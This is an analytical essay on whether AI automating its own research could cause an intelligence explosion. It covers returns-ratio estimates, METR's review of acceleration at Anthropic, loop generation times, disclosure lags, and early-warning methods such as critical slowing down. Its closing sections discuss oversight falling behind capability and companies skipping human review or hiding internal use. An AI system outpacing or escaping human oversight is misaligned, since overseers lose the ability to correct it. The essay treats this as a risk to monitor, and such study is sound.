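|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

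Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, so this estimate deserves extra weight. But AI companies were also rapidly buying more computing power for experiments. If that computing power produced part of the gains, attributing them all to researchers will make the estimate too high. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a chance of about 50% that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

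Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the ratio stayed within the higher estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, and nothing else got in the way.

They also describe possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. The most important uncertainty is probably whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause one. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

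The standard model also treats the quality and quantity of research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates efficiency, which determines how much research labour a given amount of computing power supplies, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

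Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks quickly, but the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns ratio for capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

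When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data come from past AI development. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest improvement led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process.

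Szilard and Zinn's first count of the neutrons from fission was also too rough to show whether the value was above or below the threshold. Later physicists could improve the estimate by repeating the measurement on the same kind of uranium, but the ratio AI researchers have to estimate may change while they collect the data.

### Progress without a natural unit

There is no agreed way to measure AI capability as directly as physicists count neutrons, and the choice of measure can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that both descriptions are fair.

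The value of r also depends on the unit. If A grows with a feedback exponent of 1.2 and we measure A² instead, the exponent becomes 1.1. Such a change can't move r across 1, but taking a logarithm can turn accelerating growth into steady growth or steady growth into a slowdown. Researchers therefore prefer to estimate the returns ratio for efficiency, where they can at least measure how much computing power a fixed task needs, but efficiency is only part of what people mean by intelligence.

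Some measures can go to infinity harmlessly. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between mistakes could become infinite by a certain date, but this would only mean that the system had become 100% reliable at those tasks. Another popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. If it became infinite, AI would have mastered the kinds of tasks in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

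Even with a perfect unit, measurements over a limited range could not settle whether growth will explode, because r may change later. An exponent above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but the easy improvements could run out next year, and an exponent below 1 could rise as AI takes over more of the work. Near the threshold, small differences in r lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI progress are rough. Fermi knew from theory which quantity would fall to zero and why. The formula dA/dt = cA^r, however, is mainly a convenient assumption, and nobody has shown that AI research must follow it.

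### What the figures from Anthropic measure

The best public evidence about the loop inside an AI company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

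Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

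Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it saw far more evidence than any outside analyst.

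For AI research, k would be the amount of further progress that each new improvement causes, which these numbers don't measure. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38% of current progress. In a pile, that would mean k was 0.38. But the 38% here reflects the help researchers get from everything AI can now do, including abilities that came from bigger computers and human ideas.

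Suppose an AI assistant halved the time every research project took, and later assistants were no better at research. Progress would become twice as fast and then stay at that speed. A company at the start of an intelligence explosion could also measure a doubling in its first year, but its next generation of AI would speed up research again. A single comparison between two periods can't distinguish these cases. Forethought similarly argues that automating research causes an initial speed-up, which can fade if the feedback is too weak.

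Anthropic also estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. They report that the share had been 1% in March. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude leads the work that matters most for progress.

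The 26% is a share of tasks, and even a large share is little evidence of feedback. If Claude did its part instantly and people spread the time they saved over everything else, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. The share isn't equivalent to k, even though the formula for a pile with a k of 0.26 looks the same. At 100%, the formula would give infinite speed, while the real speed would depend on how many AI researchers the company's computers could run and how good they were. The share also can't keep growing as it did between March and August, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

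Both figures are useful as warnings that AI is doing more of the work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can set such a threshold wherever it thinks caution should begin, without knowing where r = 1 lies.

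A company could estimate r more directly by repeating the same test with each new generation of AI. It would give the current model a fixed amount of computing power and time to make the current system more efficient, then record the percentage gain. If later models achieved larger gains despite starting from better systems, their greater ability would be outweighing the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and r would be above 1 over that range. The company would have to start early, because it can't fairly rerun an old round once the staff have learned of later discoveries or the model has been trained on them. It would also have to record how much people and experiments contributed, or it could mistake the effect of a larger budget for stronger feedback.

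## Generation times, delays and visibility in AI feedback loops

The standard model, dA/dt = cA^r, assumes that every gain in AI capability speeds up research immediately. But a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and deploy that system before the system can help find the next improvement. The time this takes is the loop's generation time, T. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that T, which most models leave out, determines whether a loop could reach infinite capability in finite time, even in theory.

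### Constant loops and shrinking loops

Suppose each loop takes three months and squares the capability, A. Starting from 2, A grows to 4, 16, 256 and, after a year, 65,536. After two years it is about 10⁷⁷. This growth overtakes any exponential, but A is finite at every date because only four loops fit into a year and each adds a finite amount.

The doubling time still shrinks towards zero. A doubles once in the first three-month loop, eight times in the fourth, and 128 times in the eighth, or about once every 17 hours. Someone who tracked only the doubling time could easily conclude that A would reach infinity on a certain date, although T had not changed.

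Now suppose that each loop takes half as long as the last. In an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster. They need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

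Infinitely many loops fit into four years, so the speed becomes infinite. This would happen even if each loop added a fixed amount to the speed instead of doubling it.

The loops also have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If they took 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, T would approach zero, but the total time would grow without limit. About 12,000 loops would fit into the first ten years.

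A minimum loop time prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time. If Solomonoff's loops could not get shorter than a month, the first five would take just under four years, after which speed would double every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a similar course plausible, in which growth accelerates while AI shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential once the loop can get no shorter, and finally levels off. Such limits would not make the process safe, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would, as the paper points out, fit a decade of human-led progress into every year.

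### From decades to seconds

AI research contains many loops, and their generation times differ enormously. The figures below come from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and Forethought.

| What AI improves | Time around the loop |
|---|---|
| The machines that print chips, such as a successor to today's extreme-ultraviolet machines | Decades |
| The number of chip factories | Years |
| Chip technology | Many months |
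| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | About three months |
| Post-training, which teaches the model to solve problems and follow instructions | Days to months |
| The software that lets a model act as an agent | Seconds |

Outsiders mostly have to guess at AI generation times. In *gw's Shortform*, a set of pseudonymous comments, gw (2026) infers from public information that OpenAI's last two big pretraining efforts were five or six months apart. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

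The fastest loops are probably the weakest. An agent can rewrite its own software in seconds, but its underlying model stays the same, so the gains should soon run out. Forethought expects developers to exploit the short loops first and then turn to longer ones, while trying to shorten those too. The generation time that matters could therefore rise for a while.

### Which steps resemble delayed neutrons

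Pesce compares training runs and chip plants to delayed neutrons. The comparison fits any slow step that some improvements can avoid, just as prompt neutrons avoid the delay in a reactor. A slow step that every improvement has to go through limits the speed of the feedback loop more firmly.

AI models can improve without more pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Yet GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers.

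Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much of the progress in models that anyone can download happens without better pretraining. At a fixed pretraining loss, their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a company that stopped improving its pretraining would progress about half as fast. The estimate doesn't show whether post-training could keep accelerating on its own, which would be the equivalent of prompt criticality.

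Companies can also shorten pretraining. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a tenth, a company could repeat its last three-month run in about nine days, but it would get the same model again. To get a much better one, it would have to use some or all of the saved computation for a longer run, so shortening the loop partly limits the gain per loop.

Experiments are harder to avoid, because researchers need the result of one to choose the next. With ten times as many chips, they can run ten experiments at once, but they can't finish a sequence of ten any sooner. Choosing better experiments does help, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI does this. In the study, AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer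 ran the experiments for each participant, one at a time, for up to 40 hours on a single chip.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, so the gain may be smaller in research where each experiment takes weeks.

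The number of available chips could also determine how fast the feedback loop runs. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. But it does not test the milder view, which he considers more plausible, that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

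Some algorithms make this cap more likely because they save little computing power in small training runs and much more in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson explains how they can inflate estimates of progress. In his hypothetical example, a company's new algorithms do the work of 3.3 times as much computing power at the new, larger scale, but only 2.5 times as much at the old one. If the supply of chips stopped growing, only the smaller gain would be available.

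Davidson expects this to be only a small drag on an intelligence explosion, but a drop from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. If Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns ratio had the same bias, correcting it would move the estimate from 1.07, just above the threshold, to about 0.8, clearly below it. Since Davidson made his numbers up, this calculation shows only how sensitive the answer is to such a bias. He asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle it.

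Human review is different because a company can drop it. Suppose a loop consists of 12 weeks of training and one week in which people examine the new model. Skipping the review shortens the loop by only 8%. If training later takes one week, skipping the review halves the loop. As the other steps get faster, a company therefore gains more by removing the delay that gives people time to notice a problem.

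Some delays probably can't be removed. People or robots have to build factories and install machines, and some experiments give no useful answer until they have run for a long time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives reasons like these for expecting every loop to have some minimum time. The argument for a minimum is good, but it gives little help in estimating how long it is. Forethought puts the theoretical limit at about 100 times the recent pace. At that pace, effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would double roughly every day instead of every three months.

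### What a lag would hide

The formula 2^(L/D), which gave the growth of an epidemic during a delay, also applies to AI if some measure of capability doubles steadily. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models at choosing experiments had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that it had doubled every 14 months.

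If a company uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, outsiders need a month to test it, and a government needs three months to respond, the total lag, L, is six months.

| Total lag | Doubling every 1.7 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.4-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 12-fold | 4-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
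| 9 months | 39-fold | 8-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 12 months | 133-fold | 16-fold | 5.3-fold | 1.8-fold |

By the time the government acted, the best models would be about four times as efficient at this task as the one that prompted the response.

The last column uses another result from the same experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and looked only at the quality of each model's final result, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no acceleration. AI was reaching good results much sooner, but the quality of its final results was improving at the old pace. The trend in speed matters more for the length of the loop, though the trend in quality may be the better guide to what AI can ultimately discover.

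The three-month trend covers less than a year, so it is a weak basis for predicting the next year. The table also treats growth as smooth, but new models arrive in steps, so a four-month lag may hide either no new model or a large jump. A model four times as efficient at choosing experiments would not make all of AI research four times as fast, because training and other work would still take time.

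### Who gets to see the data

OpenAI's pretraining record shows how much of a lag can come from a decision not to publish. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code kept out of training.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

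The public therefore learned of the change about nine months after it began, and the outside analysis accounted for only two days of that. OpenAI could have published each figure when it finished a model, and outsiders could then probably have suspected the change by the summer. They could not have recognised it in February, because they would have needed several more models to tell a lasting change from a single good result. A capability that doubles every three months grows fourfold in six months and eightfold in nine.

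According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. The record does not show what caused this acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits its test set is small.

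gw offers a more ordinary explanation than AI feedback. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, the steep decline should end when the backlog runs out. If loss keeps falling as fast through 2027, this explanation will become much less likely.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break also doesn't appear in two general indices of capability. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long outputs, which a text-prediction test would miss. An outsider who watched only one kind of measure could therefore see a dramatic acceleration or none, depending on which one they watched.

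Anthropic's case was nearly the reverse. METR could see the internal data but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny adds that METR took no payment for the work.

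METR judged that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but this judgement became public only on 5 November, 113 days later. A quantity that doubles every three months grows about 2.4-fold in that time.

Public data had already shown part of this. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the page's pseudonymous writer points out that ordinary benchmark scores show Anthropic's progress speeding up in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and the writer suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit later. The redacted evidence might help to decide between this explanation and METR's view that AI assistance caused most of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check.

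OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same trade-off, since data that would warn the public can also help competitors. Pachocki wrote that publishing gave rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but that shared safety measures were more urgent. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) called OpenAI's openness "great and rare". Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid speeding up other developers, and not speeding them up also has some value for safety. On 4 December, two weeks after OpenAI published its record, Anthropic released its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

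### Foresight, secrecy and pauses

Health officials learn about infections after they happen, but AI developers can often predict a gain before it happens. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company planning a large run can therefore estimate part of the result and decide on precautions before the model exists. The public learns about the gain nine months after it happens.

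Companies can also hide what they know. A company can use a model internally for months without telling anyone, whereas sick people eventually go to a doctor regardless of what anyone wants. A lack of alarming data from a company is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an empty hospital ward.

On the other hand, a company can delay its next training run until people have examined the last model, whereas an epidemic keeps growing while officials deliberate. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each one only after they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Agreeing on the limits beforehand would remove most of the delay in deciding what to do.

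A limit on loss alone would let post-training continue. If Ivanov's estimate carried over to the leading companies and half the speed meant twice the doubling time, a capability that had doubled every three months would still double during a six-month pause, instead of quadrupling. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train, so the next run might recover much of the lost progress. Companies that paused would slow only their own loops unless their rivals agreed to the same limits.

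## Does AI takeoff have the structure that critical slowing down detects?

Even if AI companies published all their figures promptly, outsiders would still need to know which pattern to look for. Critical slowing down is attractive because it can appear before a threshold, while the average still looks normal. The method requires a system with a steady state, slowly changing conditions, small disturbances, and a recovery rate that falls to zero at the threshold. The standard model of AI progress does not meet the last condition, because recovery does not slow at all as growth approaches the point where it accelerates by itself.

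### Treating the growth rate as the steady quantity

AI capability, A, keeps rising, so it has no fixed level to return to after a disturbance. The best quantity to track instead is its growth rate, G, the proportional increase in A per year. A failed project or a lucky discovery may push G away from its usual value, and if G then returns, we can measure how long that takes.

The derivation that follows is new, but it uses only the standard model, in which dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^r when AI does the research. C stands for research inputs such as computing power. Dividing by A gives

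G = δ × C^λ × A^(r − 1)

Suppose that C grows at a rate n. Since A grows at the rate G, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d(ln G)/dt = λn − (1 − r)G

Growing inputs push the growth rate up, and if r is below 1, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down. The two balance at

settled growth rate = λn/(1 − r)

A small departure from this value shrinks at the rate (1 − r) × G. At the settled value of G, the factor 1 − r cancels, so the recovery rate is λn, which does not depend on r.

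The table uses λ = 0.5 and inputs that grow 2.5-fold a year, so n is 0.92 and λn is 0.46 per year. The 2.5-fold figure is the middle of the twofold to threefold range that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites for staff growth at leading AI companies. The last column shows the recovery time of a nuclear pile whose k equals r.

| r | Settled doubling time of capability | Recovery time | Recovery time of a pile with k = r |
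|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 2.2 years | 1 generation |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 2.2 years | 2 generations |
| 0.8 | 3.6 months | 2.2 years | 5 generations |
| 0.9 | 1.8 months | 2.2 years | 10 generations |
| 0.95 | 0.9 months | 2.2 years | 20 generations |

In both systems the level climbs steeply near the threshold, but only the nuclear pile takes longer to settle. In the AI model, the restoring pull per unit of progress weakens as r approaches 1, but progress speeds up by exactly the factor that offsets this.

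The variance of G can still rise. If chance events typically change the growth rate by 10%, the swings get larger in absolute terms as G rises, while the autocorrelation stays the same. An analyst who checked only the variance would see a warning, but could have learned as much from the average growth rate.

Recovery does slow in this model when n falls. If companies cut the growth of their inputs from 2.5-fold to 1.2-fold a year, the recovery time rises from 2.2 to 11 years. Autocorrelation would then rise as it does near a tipping point, even though capability was heading for slower growth.

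### What a two-year recovery time means for short records

The value of λ is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general, which would make the recovery time about 17 months. Chan and colleagues use a central estimate of 1.4 for AI, which would make it nine months.

Even nine months is long compared with the available data. With six years of data and a recovery time of 2.2 years, the approximation that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used for the Atlantic would give a standard error of about 85% for the estimated variance. Reducing the error to 20% would take more than a century of data.

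The steep rise in Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research during 2026 suggests that conditions also change too quickly for the method. It works only if the recovery time is much shorter than the time over which conditions change. If the strength of the feedback changes substantially within a year, the recovery time is instead about twice as long. Rietkerk and colleagues point out that in real systems it can be hard to tell a stable state from a long transition between states. AI growth over the past few years could easily be such a transition.

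This affects the published estimates of the returns ratio because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the method behind them assumes that growth has settled. Suppose the true ratio is 1, with λ and β both 0.5, and input growth jumps from 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Two years later, efficiency growth is still catching up, and dividing it by input growth gives 0.67 instead of 1, which is a large error given how close the estimates are to the threshold.

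The delay could also hide the moment when r passes 1. Suppose r, measured at each moment as the percentage change in the speed of progress for each 1% gain in capability, has risen by 0.1 a year for many years. With λn at 0.46, the doubling time is 5.8 months when r is 0.9, 4.0 months when r is 1, and 2.1 months when r is 1.1. It shortens by the same 1.8 months each year on both sides of the threshold. The growth rate then becomes infinite 2.2 years after r passes 1, unless a minimum generation time or some other limit prevents it.

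### A reciprocal plot for growth

Fermi got a usable forecast by plotting a reciprocal, and the same approach helps here. The equation for G becomes

d(1/G)/dt = (1 − r) − λn/G

If inputs are constant, n is zero and 1/G changes at the rate 1 − r. It rises in a straight line when r is below 1, stays level when r is 1, and falls when r is above 1. The doubling time, 0.69/G, does the same. At r = 0.8 it lengthens by 0.14 months every month, and at r = 1.2 it shortens by the same amount.

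In Fermi's plot, the pile reached its threshold when the line hit zero. Here, growth reaches the threshold and becomes self-accelerating when the slope changes sign, and the line hits zero only on the date when growth would become infinite. The plot could therefore show self-acceleration some time before that date.

The reciprocal equation also applies to large disturbances. The gap between 1/G and its settled value closes at the rate λn whatever its size. When r is below 1, the model has no second state to tip into, so a shock can start an explosion only by changing r.

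The first difficulty with the plot is noise. If the doubling time starts at six months, a year at r = 1.05 shortens it to 5.6 months, and a year at r = 0.95 lengthens it to 6.4. A 7% change in either direction would be undetectable in data as rough as METR's figures for Anthropic.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out how well an ideal observer could do. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting pace, and has to decide between steady exponential growth and one specific rate of acceleration. The acceleration raises the rate of arrival by a fixed proportion with each improvement. If ℓ is the logarithm of that increase, an error rate of 5% requires about

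3.2/ℓ^(2/3) improvements

when ℓ is small. The table gives their exact results for a capability that starts out doubling every 4.5 months and has a feedback exponent of 1.39.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decide | Average time left before the explosion (5% to 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) |
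| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.9 to 2.8) |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months (0.1 to 0.6) |

Most of the time is left for a response when improvements are many and small, but almost none is left when they are few and big. Li and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, and real observers would do worse. If the starting pace is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. If the rate of acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to show up in the sample. Improvements are also hard to count, because some can turn out to be wrong. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and three had to be taken down a day later because of a sign error.

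Growth in inputs can reverse the answer. Suppose the doubling time falls over a year from 6 months to 5.2. Someone who assumes constant inputs will calculate an r of about 1.1 and conclude that an explosion has begun. But if inputs were growing 2.5-fold a year and λ is 0.5, then λn/G is about 0.3 and r is only about 0.8. This correction serves the same purpose as Fermi's correction for the size of the pile, but Fermi could calculate the size from the bricks, whereas nobody knows λ well.

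The form of growth may also differ from the standard model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a hypothetical example with growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months. Their reciprocals are 10, 5 and 3.3 months. A straight line through the first two reaches zero in month 3, and a line through the last two reaches it in month 5. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the reciprocals fall more and more slowly and never reach zero.

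Extrapolating a reciprocal has gone wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite a month before that date.

AI progress could also accelerate only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI speeds up only some parts of the work. If training a model takes two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, total cost soon depends almost entirely on the other. 1/G would fall during the spurt and then rise again. Similarly, Tadepalli separates returns to efficiency from returns to capability. The weaker of the two sets the long-run pace, but an early slope may reflect the stronger. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET,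 argues more broadly that new data may not settle whether progress will accelerate, because experts disagree partly over their assumptions about how AI research works.

Measuring the links in the loop separately would avoid waiting for growth to settle. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in a general index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. That is 60% of the threshold, which in the standard model would eventually make growth 2.5 times as fast as without feedback. This rough estimate gives the distance to the threshold directly, which no measure of recovery time could do here.

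### Sudden changes inside a training run

Even if AI progress as a whole lacks the right structure, parts of it might have a tipping point. The most studied case is the training of a single model, where some abilities appear abruptly while the average error falls smoothly. In "grokking", for example, a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule.

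Some of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting a ten-digit answer entirely right rises from 11% to 60%. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites this kind of objection to apparent jumps and argues that researchers should measure the underlying transition carefully. It also notes that "double descent", in which test error rises before falling again, is mathematically a fold in a simple linear model. Folds can therefore occur in machine learning, but the paper puts grokking in a different class.

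Researchers disagree about what kind of transition grokking is. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a chance escape from a state that traps the network. The average wait grows exponentially with the ratio of the batch size (the number of examples per training step) to the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the network). If this is right, grokking is closer to tipping by a shock, and slowing need not come first. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) instead describes an instability that builds gradually. But its main signal separated the runs that grokked from the others only in hindsight, and a similar signal appeared in runs that never grokked.

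*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found critical slowing down in a language model. The study varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and tracked how often a proper noun appeared at each position in the text. At intermediate temperatures this frequency took longer to settle, and the effect emerged after about 100 training steps. The slowing occurred across positions in the generated text, so it does not show that training slows down before a new ability appears.

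*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) proposes another warning sign, a rise in spelling errors. A small model made more of them during its transition than in the 100 rounds of training before it. Models also get worse during training for many ordinary reasons, so the sign needs testing on runs where no new ability follows.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did run such tests. It trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points, and forecast when each would learn to continue a pattern from earlier in its text. This ability depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. The appearance of that component almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned the skill, with a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training. A rule based on the training error ranked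 the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe also built models that could not learn the skill. In one artificial language, looking back at the previous word was useful for another reason, and the component appeared in all ten models that could never learn the skill. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well as the component removed these false alarms. In the grokking experiments, a generic signal based on the network's overall mathematical structure did worse. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but raised false alarms in a fresh test. Another forecaster, tuned to avoid false alarms, stopped giving warnings when the training method changed.

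*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) also relies on a known mechanism. It uses the time a network's weights take to shrink to a critical size to predict when the network will grok. These results favour measuring a known cause over looking for critical slowing down, but they come from small models. A company training a frontier model usually has only one run to observe, has changed the training recipe since its last model, and has no list of the components that a dangerous ability needs.

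### Overloaded oversight, markets and breakthroughs

Human institutions often have steady states. Suppose a safety team can investigate 50 reports of AI misbehaviour a week and receives 40. If a bad release adds 100 extra reports, the team clears them in ten weeks. If the team normally receives 49 a week, the same backlog takes 100 weeks to clear, and if it receives 51, the backlog never clears. Recovery slows as the load approaches capacity, and a company could measure this with records it already keeps.

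This threshold is separate from r = 1. Li and colleagues give an example in which capability grows only exponentially and nearly all AI labour eventually goes into oversight. Oversight still falls ever further behind, because progress in oversight gets harder more quickly than progress in capability. A slowly clearing backlog would therefore be a warning about control, whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming.

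Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, show that measuring the wrong variable can hide or even reverse the signal. A team that handles easy reports first may keep its average response time steady while serious cases pile up. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) similarly concludes that a lack of clear signals is not evidence that a system is far from a transition.

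Reports would probably also rise and fall with each model release. *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems* (Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that normally jumps between two states in every cycle but eventually stops jumping. The timing of the jump within the cycle gave a better warning than variance or autocorrelation. A safety team could similarly record how long before each release it finishes with the previous one.

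Markets may tip too, because investors can lose confidence together, and AI companies pay for computing power partly with investors' money. Researchers have looked for critical slowing down before financial crashes, but the earlier record of seven false alarms is not encouraging. A crash would also reduce n, so a warning of one would be a warning of slower progress in AI.

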